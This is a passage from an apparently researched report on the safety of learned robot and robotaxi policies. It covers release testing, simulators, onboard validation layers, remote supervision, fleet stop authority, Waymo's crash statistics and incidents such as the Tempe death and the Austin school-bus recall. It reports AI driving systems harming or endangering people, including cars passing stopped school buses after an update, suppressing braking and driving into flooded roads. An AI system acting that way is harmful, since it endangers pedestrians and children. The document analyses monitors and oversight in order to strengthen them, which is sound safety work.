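The table applies this with c = 95% and a goal 100 times stricter than the target.

| Confidence before testing (θ) | Miles needed for RAND's target | Robot trials needed for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 52,000 |
| 50% | 273 million | 29,700 |
| 90% | 69 million | 7,500 |

Good evidence gathered before the test can therefore cut the testing by three-quarters, and well-founded doubt can nearly double it. θ is the weak point, because a company that wants to release a product has an incentive to choose an optimistic value. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on history, such as the share of similar systems that passed similar checks and later proved sound. They also warn against basing safety claims on a falling rate of human takeovers.

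### How much evidence survives an update

Under the strictest rule, tests of the old model don't count as evidence that the retrained one is reliable. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. Robot makers who followed this rule would need 30,000 new trials after every retraining to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

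Discarding all earlier evidence seems excessive if an update changes little. Zhao and colleagues treat a thoroughly retrained model as having a new failure rate, but let assessors use what they know about how the old and new rates are related. Suppose engineers are 95% sure that the old policy causes harm in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, and 90% sure that retraining hasn't made it more dangerous. They can then be at least 85% sure that the new policy's rate of harm is also below 1 in 100,000. By the formula above, they would need about 13,400 trials without harm to become 95% sure that the new rate is below 1 in 10,000.

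That 90% needs its own evidence. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, 6 of the 19 main retraining runs across five tasks ended with a lower success rate than the policy they started from. Some of these drops were small enough to be due to chance, and all six runs used only two to eight robots. Still, a maker with that record couldn't reasonably be 90% sure that its next update would do no damage.

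A company can also build confidence through staged rollout. It releases a version to a few machines, and each period without a failure justifies a larger group. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reviews a method by Bishop and colleagues for calculating how likely the fleet is to get through the next period without a failure, which the company can use to limit the size of the rollout. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), Bishop and colleagues limit risk in this way because early safety claims have a real chance of being wrong. The people near the first machines carry more of that risk, so a company shouldn't use rollout to replace tests it could have done in private.

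### Can a simulator predict how a robot will behave?

Simulation could supply many more trials, if its results match reality. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which began in 2023, measures part of that match for driving. Competitors receive one second of recorded traffic and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times. The challenge scores how closely the simulations match the recordings on features such as speed, distance between vehicles, collisions and departures from the road. A simulator can score well on ordinary traffic even if it handles rare crashes badly.

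A robot simulator also has to model contact accurately. A small error in friction can change whether a simulated cup slides or tips over, and cloth, rope and liquids change shape as they move.

Researchers usually judge robot simulators by how well simulated scores track real ones across several policies. *SimFoundry* (2026) explains two common measures. Pearson correlation, r, shows how closely the paired scores follow a straight line, and equals 1 when they fit a rising line exactly. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures ranking errors. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real-world score between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences across all policies. An MMRV of zero means the simulator ranked every policy correctly.

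Recent results look impressive. *WorldComposer* (2026) found r = 0.91 across three tasks and four types of policy. Other researchers use video world models, which generate the next camera images from the robot's movements. *RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight policies inside such a model and got r = 0.989 against a ranking from real robots. The evaluation took 100 hours on a single high-end chip. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies on 90 sessions each and found r = 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002.

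The last of these is less useful for release decisions than it looks, because the world model received the first image and the policy's whole sequence of actions, so the policy couldn't react to what the model generated. If the actions came from the real sessions, as the matched design suggests, the risk of running the policy on a real robot had already been taken. *RoboWorld*'s closed-loop test is closer to what a release decision requires. In both studies, a general-purpose AI model judged the robot's success from the generated video, so its errors could affect the scores.

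A high correlation also doesn't mean that a simulator gives the right failure rate. If three policies succeed 70%, 80% and 90% of the time in reality and 50%, 60% and 70% in simulation, r is exactly 1, but every simulated rate is 20 points too low. *GSWorld* (2025) reports a strong correlation, yet one policy's success rate averaged 55.0% in reality and 43.5% in simulation. Its largest gap was in pouring sauce, where it succeeded 60% of the time in reality and 40% in simulation. Underestimating success is safer than overestimating it. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also reports strong correlations, but with slightly higher scores in simulation than in reality. Its test scenes came from the same kinds of situations that the simulator was trained on, which probably made prediction easier.

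Evidence that one simulator predicts real performance doesn't show that another will. In *PolaRiS* (2025), nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on the LIBERO benchmark, though some did well on real robots and others did badly. An openly available video model often generated false details when the robot touched objects. *PolaRiS*'s own simulator tracked real performance well, but its developers don't recommend it as a complete replacement for real tests.

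The most relevant evidence on model updates comes from *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), which compared stages in the training of a single policy. As a robot learned to pack soft toys, its real success rate peaked after 5,000 training steps and fell sharply by 7,000. Its simulated success rate also peaked and fell at those points, so engineers would have seen the regression in simulation. But the real and simulated rates sometimes differed in value, and the researchers ran only 16 to 27 trials at each stage.

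Simulators are therefore good enough to reject a bad update or choose between candidates, but not to show that harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. These studies used simulators to predict success, and none tested whether simulators could predict rare injuries.

### A second check while the machine is working

Testing will miss some faults, so many machines also check the learned policy's choices while they operate. Waymo's Driver proposes a path, and a separate validation layer on the car compares it with physical limits and traffic laws. If the path would break a limit or risk a collision, the layer blocks it. Waymo says this layer is independent and also uses AI.

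The value of such a check depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the Driver. The chance that both fail is

P(both fail) = P(Driver errs) × P(check misses the error, given that the Driver erred).

Suppose the Driver proposes a dangerous path once in 1,000 difficult situations, and the check misses 1% of dangerous paths in general. If their mistakes are unrelated, a dangerous path gets through once in 100,000 such situations. But if the check misses half of the Driver's actual mistakes, perhaps because neither recognises a pedestrian behind a pram, a dangerous path gets through once in 2,000.

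Waymo says the foundation model that the Driver shares with the Simulator and the Critic also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the onboard layer relies on those signals, or on the same list of detected objects, a shared error could affect both the proposed path and the check. For example, a traffic-law check can't protect a pedestrian the car hasn't detected. Waymo's posts don't explain which sensors, detections or training data the layer shares with the Driver, so its independence is plausible but outsiders can't yet verify it.

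The company could test the validation layer by deleting a pedestrian from the Driver's detections in simulation and checking whether the layer still stops the car. It could also publish how many of the Driver's dangerous proposals the layer caught in real driving. These records would need detail, as Salako and Muhammad explain with an example of a monitor that makes two needless interventions and misses two dangers in 50,000 decisions. If the log records only that there were four errors, assessors may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even when they try to be cautious.

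Robots can use simpler checks. In *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, Ando proposes treating a model's output as a request that other software may reject. Each request would state its limits on speed, force and distance from people, along with a fallback in case it is rejected. It would also expire, perhaps after half a second, so the robot couldn't act on an old image. Controllers on the robot would have the final authority to stop it, even if the model ran on a distant server.

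A distance limit has to allow for the time the robot takes to stop. Safety guidance for industrial robots commonly assumes that a person may approach at 1.6 metres per second. Suppose an arm moving towards them at 1 metre per second takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds to stop. The person covers 0.8 metres in that time. The arm covers 0.1 metres before it starts braking and about 0.2 while it brakes. The robot must begin reacting when the person is at least 1.1 metres away, plus a margin for sensor errors. If an update makes the arm faster, the old distance is no longer safe.

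A force sensor and a simple speed limiter can be much more independent of the policy than a second AI model, because they don't need to recognise what is in front of them. They also don't change when engineers retrain the policy, so more of the evidence that they work still applies after an update. But Zhao and colleagues point out that retraining changes which failures a safety system has to handle. For example, a limiter that caught every fast swing by the old policy may be useless if the new policy makes slow movements with a knife.

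### The cost of waiting

Delaying a release can also cause injuries. If a robot sometimes drops boxes near people and engineers have a fix, the robot keeps running the old policy while they test the new one. Wang and colleagues make a related argument about performance, that robots adapt slowly to new conditions when they have to finish collecting data before engineers retrain and redeploy the policy.

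The invented fleet of 1,000 robots does 2.1 million tasks a week. Suppose the current policy causes harm in 1 in 10,000 tasks, and an update would halve that rate. But there is a 10% chance that the update contains a hidden fault that would instead raise the rate to 1 in 1,000.

| Choice | Expected harmful events in the first week |
|---|---|
| Keep the old version | 210 |
| Release to every robot, with no rollback that week | 305 |
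| Release to every robot, with rollback after one day if there is a fault | 143 |
| Release to 5% of robots, with no rollback that week | 215 |

Immediate release is the worst choice without rollback and the best with a reliable one-day rollback. Even without rollback, it would beat waiting if the chance of a hidden fault were below about 5%. Releasing quickly is therefore easiest to justify when a company can detect harm within hours, which is difficult if the robots are in private homes or if an injury takes days to become apparent. The table also counts all harm equally, so replacing a hundred bruised feet with one crushed hand would count as an improvement, although it may be worse.

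While engineers test a fix, a company can often reduce the harm by barring its robots from the dangerous task, as Waymo kept its cars off flood-prone roads before it had better software. Customers lose some service in the meantime, but the restriction is usually quick to test. The company still needs evidence that the update fixes the fault before releasing it.

### A release rule for one robot update

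Suppose the warehouse humanoid from the operating-domain example is already approved to carry plastic bags but succeeds with only 60% of them, so engineers have retrained it. The maker defines harm as hitting a person, dropping a load within two metres of someone, or exceeding the force limit against a person. It requires harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, and writes down the following rule before testing begins.

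| Gate | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Past failures | In simulation, the robot faces 400 old failures 20 times each, because a learned policy can act differently each time. No harmful failure that an earlier version had fixed may return. |
| Wider simulation | In 100,000 tasks, the new policy causes no more harm than the old one with any type of load. A pass allows real tests but doesn't count as proof of safety. |
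| Closed test area | Each version moves 1,200 boxes and 400 bags, using robots that supplied no training data. Success with bags must rise, and success with boxes must not fall by a statistically clear amount. |
| Runtime checks | Engineers replace the policy's output with dangerous commands 3,000 times, using dummies in place of people. The speed, force and distance limits must stop every one. |
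| Safety review | Someone outside the training team approves an updated safety case, which states what evidence comes from the old version and why it still applies. |
| Supervised work | Twenty robots complete 37,000 tasks in warehouses, each with a person ready to stop it. There must be no harm, including harm that a person prevented. |
| Staged rollout | Fifty robots at varied sites use the policy for two days, then 250 for two days, then all 1,000. |

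The supervised stage requires 37,000 tasks instead of 30,000 because the maker may test two candidates. It splits the 5% risk of a candidate passing by chance between them, so each needs −ln(0.025) × 10,000 clean tasks. Twenty robots can complete that many in just over six days.

The first candidate raises success with bags from 60% to 91% and barely changes success with boxes. On the third day of supervised work, it swings a bag towards a worker and the supervisor stops it. When engineers simulate the next second without the intervention, the bag hits the worker's face in 14 of 20 runs. The candidate fails, even though it has completed about 15,000 tasks without an injury. The fleet keeps the old policy, and the maker sets its robots to leave bags to people for now.

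The engineers add the swing to the library of past failures, retrain the policy and start again from the first gate. The second candidate completes all 37,000 supervised tasks cleanly. The rule could easily have rejected it too, since even a policy that causes harm only once in 100,000 tasks has a 31% chance of failing this stage. A maker that finds this risk too high should run a longer test that allows one or two events, with the number fixed in advance.

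During the rollout, every robot with the new policy goes back to the old one if any harmful event occurs or if the number of times the runtime checks stop a robot rises by 50%, because such a rise could be the first sign of danger. Each robot stores the old policy, which engineers have tested with the robot's current hardware. When a robot receives the order to roll back, it lowers its load onto a clear surface, then changes policy before it accepts another task. It also goes back to refusing bags until the maker has retested how the old policy handles them.

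## Supervising the fleet and stopping it

The release rule for the warehouse robots relies on people as well as tests. During supervised work, a person stands near each robot ready to stop it. Once the whole fleet has the new policy, a few people supervise a thousand robots over a network connection. They can prevent different kinds of harm than someone standing beside a robot can.

| | What the person does | Can prevent | Can't prevent |
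|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor on the spot | Watches the machine and stops it or takes over | Harm that takes a second or more to develop, even if the machine hasn't noticed it | Very fast harm, or anything that happens while the supervisor isn't looking |
| Remote assistance | Answers the machine's questions but doesn't steer it | Long stalls, and bad choices the machine is unsure about | Sudden collisions, and dangers the machine hasn't noticed |
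| Direct teleoperation | Controls the machine's movements from elsewhere | Stranded machines, and mistakes in slow tasks the policy can't manage | Harm that develops faster than the video and commands can travel |

A Waymo that meets an unusual obstruction may ask a remote agent for advice, and the agent can suggest a path around it. The car stays in control and can reject the suggestion. Driverless trucks from the American company Aurora work similarly. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Interiano (2026) writes that if nobody answers a truck's request, it should still be able to make itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway. Remote advice can cause harm, as when a Waymo passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it wrong information.

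Tesla allows more direct control. It told Senator Edward J. Markey in a letter that operators could take over a robotaxi moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph, as a last resort. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office, found that none of the seven companies he questioned would disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of a fleet's safety record depends on those staff.

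The low speed limits allow for delay. Waymo's median delay to its US agents is about 150 milliseconds each way. If a robot had the same delay and its operator took half a second to react, 0.8 seconds would pass between a child reaching towards the robot's hand and the operator's command arriving. At 1 metre per second, the robot's hand would travel 80 centimetres in that time. Home robots such as 1X's NEO rely on direct teleoperation for difficult chores, so their own force and speed limits need to stay active while a person controls them.

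### The 2018 death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

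| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software repeatedly changed its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. |
| 1.2 | The software recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. |
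| About 1 | The operator looked up. |
| 0.2 | An alert sounded and the car began a gentle slowdown. |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer. |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car didn't alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely.

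The car hit her at 39 mph. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared, the software's limit, from the start of the pause, it would have hit her at roughly 18 mph. This estimate ignores the time brakes take to reach full force. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking for whenever Uber's system was driving.

The investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and said an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or reduce its severity. They also criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight. The company had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely checked whether operators were following the rules.

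The report describes the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system closely because it usually works. The problem gets worse as the machine improves. A warehouse robot that does 300 tasks a day and causes harm in 1 of every 10,000 would do so about once every 33 days. A supervisor could watch it for weeks without needing to act, then have less than a second to respond.

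After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and let Volvo's safety systems work alongside its own. Robot companies could do the same. They could also rotate supervisors often and stage harmless faults to measure how quickly supervisors respond. If supervisors often miss the staged faults, the company shouldn't count supervision as protection. Inattentive supervisors could also fail to record near misses, which would weaken the release test.

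Remote assistance partly avoids this problem, because agents answer requests instead of watching a machine that rarely needs them. But it depends on the machine detecting when it needs help. Uber's software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for a remote agent to help. In San Antonio, Waymo's car detected the flooded road but drove on. A new robot therefore needs someone watching it in person until there is good evidence that it detects its own mistakes.

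### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Requests came in faster than agents could answer them, and some cars waited in the junctions.

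In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car couldn't proceed without help. Just over 800 of its cars entered the area, according to The Voice of San Francisco, so some must have stopped more than once. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo's cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

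City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo's protocol was to get passengers to their destinations, so it didn't suspend its service until about 5:55 pm. It then told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves so they wouldn't add to the congestion.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. But the two are hard to separate, because the software determined when the cars sent requests for help.

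The total work was probably manageable. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 cars in February 2026. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed 30 seconds of an agent's time, that would have taken 58 hours, or about 50 minutes for 70 agents. But many requests arrived together, and the agents also had other cities to serve.

Poor handling of the queue may have added to the delay. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculates that a company without a good way to prioritise and assign requests could face much longer delays than a staff shortage alone would cause. He also points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering a blocked car's request does nothing until the car in front moves.

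Waymo has since introduced a triage system and given its hotline staff more training. It can also notify the whole fleet of a regional power cut, so that cars don't need to send queries about traffic signals that have lost power, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Removing the need for queries is better than hiring more people to answer them, but engineers have to anticipate what the queries will be about.

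Under California's new rules, companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can electronically order driverless vehicles out of an area (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). The vehicles must leave within two minutes (CCJ, *California sets rules for driverless trucking*). State senator Dave Cortese introduced a bill that would also require a set ratio of remote operators to vehicles (NBC Palm Springs, 2026).

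### How many operators a robot fleet needs

A fixed ratio can be sufficient on a normal day and far too low in an emergency. Suppose each of 1,000 robots needs two minutes of help every four hours. The average number of busy operators is

1,000 × 2 ÷ 240 ≈ 8.3.

If every robot asks for help within the same ten minutes, the number needed to keep up is

1,000 × 2 ÷ 10 = 200.

Even on a normal day, nine operators would be too few, because requests arrive unevenly. The middle column below uses the Erlang C formula, a standard method for staffing call centres. It assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of one another.

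| Operators on duty | Requests that have to wait on a normal day | Time to clear one request from every robot |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 76% | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| 14 | 5% | 2 hours 23 minutes |
| 50 | Almost none | 40 minutes |
| 200 | Almost none | 10 minutes |

Few companies would pay 200 people to wait for a rare emergency. A company could instead handle requests involving danger first, reduce the number of new requests, and make sure that its robots can wait safely. The robotaxi company Zoox said in a letter to Markey that it makes fewer cars available when its remote staff are overloaded. A robot company could similarly stop assigning new tasks.

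A sudden rise in requests can also serve as an alarm. The 1,000 robots would normally make about 42 requests every ten minutes. If their problems were unrelated, the number would almost never reach 80, so a count that high would be strong evidence of a common cause. Software could then pause new work without waiting for a manager to notice the queue.

### When every robot has the same fault

Robots in a fleet are likely to fail for a common reason because they all run the same model, so a change in packaging can make them all fail at once. A thousand human workers might also be puzzled at first, but some would find a solution and show the others.

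The update channel can spread a fault even faster. If a large fleet received updates as quickly as the 16 AgiBot robots did, a bad update could reach nearly every robot within a minute. A fleet that computes its movements on remote servers can also stop all at once if those servers fail.

Attackers could exploit security flaws to cause the same kind of harm deliberately. An attacker who gains control of the update channel could install a dangerous policy on every robot, and one who steals an operator's account might be able to move robots or look through their cameras. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety and paid less attention to cybersecurity.

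Robots should reject any update without a valid digital signature, and the company should limit how many robots one account can control. Restricting remote staff to giving advice also helps. Aurora's trucks don't accept remote steering or braking commands, so an intruder with a stolen account couldn't drive one. A home robot that an operator can control directly lacks that protection, so its built-in limits matter more.

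### What a safe stop means for a robot

A machine waiting for help should be in its minimal risk condition. For a car, this usually means parking out of the way, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can still block an ambulance. Smith has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to the industry's definition of that condition, and says the San Francisco jams show why it needs one.

Waiting also uses energy. In July 2026, Waymos idling in holiday gridlock ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026).

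Reaching a stable state is harder for robots than for self-driving cars. An emergency stop on a conventional factory arm can cut power to the motors because brakes then hold the joints still. A two-legged robot has to keep making small movements to stay upright, so cutting its power would make it fall. If a 70-kilogram humanoid's centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 550 joules, roughly the energy of a 12-kilogram box dropped from 4.7 metres.

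The right way to stop also depends on what the robot is doing.

| Situation | Danger of freezing or cutting power | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Standing near someone | Without power, the robot falls on them. | Move clear, sit or kneel, then cut power. |
| Carrying a heavy box | The robot drops the box, or holds it until the battery runs out. | Lower the box onto a clear surface, then sit. |
| Gripper closed on a finger | A frozen gripper keeps squeezing. | Open the gripper first. |
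| Helping a person out of bed | The person falls, or hangs from the robot's arms. | Keep supporting them, lower them slowly and call for help. |

The last two cases are hard to tell apart from force readings alone because the robot is touching a person's body in both, but it should let go in one and hold on in the other. A simple safety controller therefore needs some information about the task, and a robot that can't reliably provide that information shouldn't lift people.

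The controller that lowers the robot to the ground should also be separate from the learned policy, so that a bad update doesn't disable it. This controller needs a reserve of battery power. If the balance controller fails, there may be no safe way to stop, and the remaining protection is to keep people out of the area where the robot could fall.

### Standards for robots that balance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers robots that need active control to balance and "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026 it was a committee draft, so experts could still change its requirements.

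The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. ISO plans a second part on integrating these robots into particular applications. ISO refers makers of household and other non-industrial robots to other standards, such as ISO 13482. The new standard therefore won't by itself settle how a humanoid should stop near a child in a home kitchen.

Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group. On that schedule, the group would finish around mid-2028. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. ISO is also developing ISO 25874, a set of requirements common to industrial and service robots, which was still a working draft that month (DPS's *Robotics — Safety requirements*).

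Companies aren't waiting for these standards. In September 2026 Agility introduced Digit 5, a humanoid designed to work near people without the barrier that earlier Digits required. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Digit 5 uses new sensors and AI to detect people nearby, and can stop or sit to avoid a collision. It also gives visual and audible warnings before it moves.

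Sitting is a sensible solution to the balance problem because a seated robot doesn't have as far to fall. But Digit 5 can carry about 50 pounds, and it can't safely sit until it has dealt with its load. It runs for 90 minutes on a charge. If the invented fleet had the same battery life and only nine operators, many robots would run out of power before an operator responded, so they would need to sit before requesting help.

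Agility's announcement describes what the company designed the robot to do. Customers would also need to know how often Digit 5 misses a person, how long it takes to sit, and whether it can still sit after a motor fails. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) expects humanoids to start working without cages within 18 months and says the standards are far from ready. If both timelines hold, such robots will reach workplaces before ISO finishes its standard.

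### Who should be able to stop the fleet

People who can see that a robot is causing danger need to be able to stop it without the maker's permission, but a stranger shouldn't be able to stop many robots at once. A robot company could divide the authority like this.

| What stops | Who can order it | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| One robot | Anyone nearby, a remote operator, or the robot's safety controller | Someone feels unsafe, the robot touches a person unexpectedly, or it starts to lose its balance |
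| One site | The shift supervisor, a workers' safety representative, or emergency services | A fire, flood or power cut, or the same dangerous fault in two robots |
| One activity everywhere | The maker's duty safety officer or a regulator | A serious injury or near miss that could happen at other sites |
| The whole fleet | The duty safety officer, or a regulator with legal power to order it | A dangerous update, signs of an intruder in the update channel, or a serious injury whose cause may affect every robot |

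In a home, any guest should be able to stop the robot with a button on its body, without an account or an app. The button should trigger the safe stopping sequence rather than simply cut the power.

Waymo's recent pauses show why the middle levels are useful. It suspended service in one city after the November floods. That same month, after California banned its cars from freeways, it stopped freeway driving across the country but kept the cars running on other streets. The freeway pause affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A robot maker could similarly stop its fleet from lifting glass but let it keep moving cardboard boxes.

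The duty officer needs authority to order a stop immediately, at any hour, even if it costs the company money. During the San Francisco power cut, the mayor had to contact Waymo's executives personally because city staff couldn't get through on the hotline. Restarting should be harder than stopping, and should require a second person's approval and evidence that the company has found the cause or made it harmless.

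Stopping a whole fleet at once can cause harm. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could obstruct the response to an earthquake or fire. A fleet of robots could likewise block corridors during an evacuation. The stop command should therefore make each robot put down its load, clear the exits and sit, in whatever sequence its situation allows.

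An attacker or a network failure could also prevent the order from arriving. One solution is for the company's servers to give each robot permission to work for 15 minutes at a time and to keep renewing it. If the renewals stop, the robot begins its stopping sequence when the permission runs out. However, any network failure longer than 15 minutes would also stop the fleet. A longer period would prevent some of those needless stops but would also let a dangerous robot keep working longer.

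## Checking in service that the fleet is safe and that fixes work

Before a company restarts a stopped fleet, it needs evidence that the fault is gone. It also needs to know whether the machines it kept running are as safe as it predicted from their release tests. Both kinds of evidence have to come from normal operation, and Waymo has published more of it than any robot maker.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

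Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with the crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
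| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Miles are an obvious unit of exposure for cars, but crashes are harder to count. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles. If a Waymo covers 100 miles and then hits someone else's car, it has had one crash in 100 miles. The Waymo would look twice as dangerous, although it and the two human drivers each crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo avoids this error by counting crashed vehicles rather than crashes, both for human drivers and for its own fleet. It includes its crashes regardless of who caused them.

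Busy streets also have more crashes than quiet ones, so Waymo matches the human rate to the places where its cars drive. If mᵢ is Waymo's mileage in a small area i, and rᵢ is the human crash rate there, the benchmark is

Σ mᵢrᵢ / Σ mᵢ.

Suppose humans have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their overall rate is 2.8. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, the matched benchmark, which is the human rate for that same mix of driving, is 4.8. A Waymo rate of 3 would look slightly worse than the overall human rate, but it is much better than the matched benchmark. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles to support conclusions.

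Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes never reach police records, whereas Waymo must report even minor contact. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The other two comparisons use no correction, which probably makes human drivers look a little safer than they are.

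Waymo can't match its cars and human drivers by time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages. The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars with few safety features. But old cars seem to explain little of the safety gap. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

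Outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, staff at IIHS, the insurers' road-safety institute, judged for themselves which robotaxi crashes were serious enough for a police report. They counted 64 in about 50 million driverless miles.

Waymo's percentages imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with an expected 1,024 for human drivers. The 95% range is roughly 79% to 85% fewer injury crashes. For serious injuries, the range is wider, at about 85% to 99% fewer, because there were only three such crashes, against an expected 58. Both ranges account for chance variation in Waymo's counts but not for error in the human benchmark. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison.

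### What a good average can hide

The average combines very different results. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Analysts have also raised the limitation that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

The average also pools every software version Waymo has used. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, engineer Philip Koopman argues that this can undermine claims of safety, because if a fault is new, the earlier miles were driven with different software and didn't predict it.

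Waymo replies that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. Both points are true, but the second means that the crash record can't be used to tell whether one release is more dangerous than the last. Waymo now drives around 4 million miles a week. In eight weeks with one release, its cars would have about 21 injury crashes at the usual rate, enough to notice if the rate doubled, but on average only about a third of a serious-injury crash. A release that tripled the risk of serious injury would probably cause one such crash in that time, and one crash could also happen by chance.

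Faults that haven't yet hurt anyone don't affect the injury crash rate. In Austin, Texas, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses illegally but didn't hit anyone, and Waymo calculates that its cars had 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers. Even if Waymo's cars had injured ten children while passing school buses, its overall reduction in injury crashes would only have fallen from 82% to 81%.

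### School buses in Austin

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, and wait until it has finished. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) why its cars sometimes drove on.

The cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo produced a software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. According to Waymo, the new predictions could cause the older feature to treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car would then drive past to clear the road. The company says this behaviour appeared only with that release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

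Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove past it. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Its notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists media reports as the prompt. At the end of October, Waymo decided to send the cars a special update rather than wait for its next regular release, and it installed the update between 5 and 17 November.

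On 5 November, the day installation began, Waymo told Austin's school district (Austin ISD) in a letter that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. Austin ISD replied on 20 November with *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). The district had recorded 19 violations since the school year began, or 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's letter. In one of those five, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

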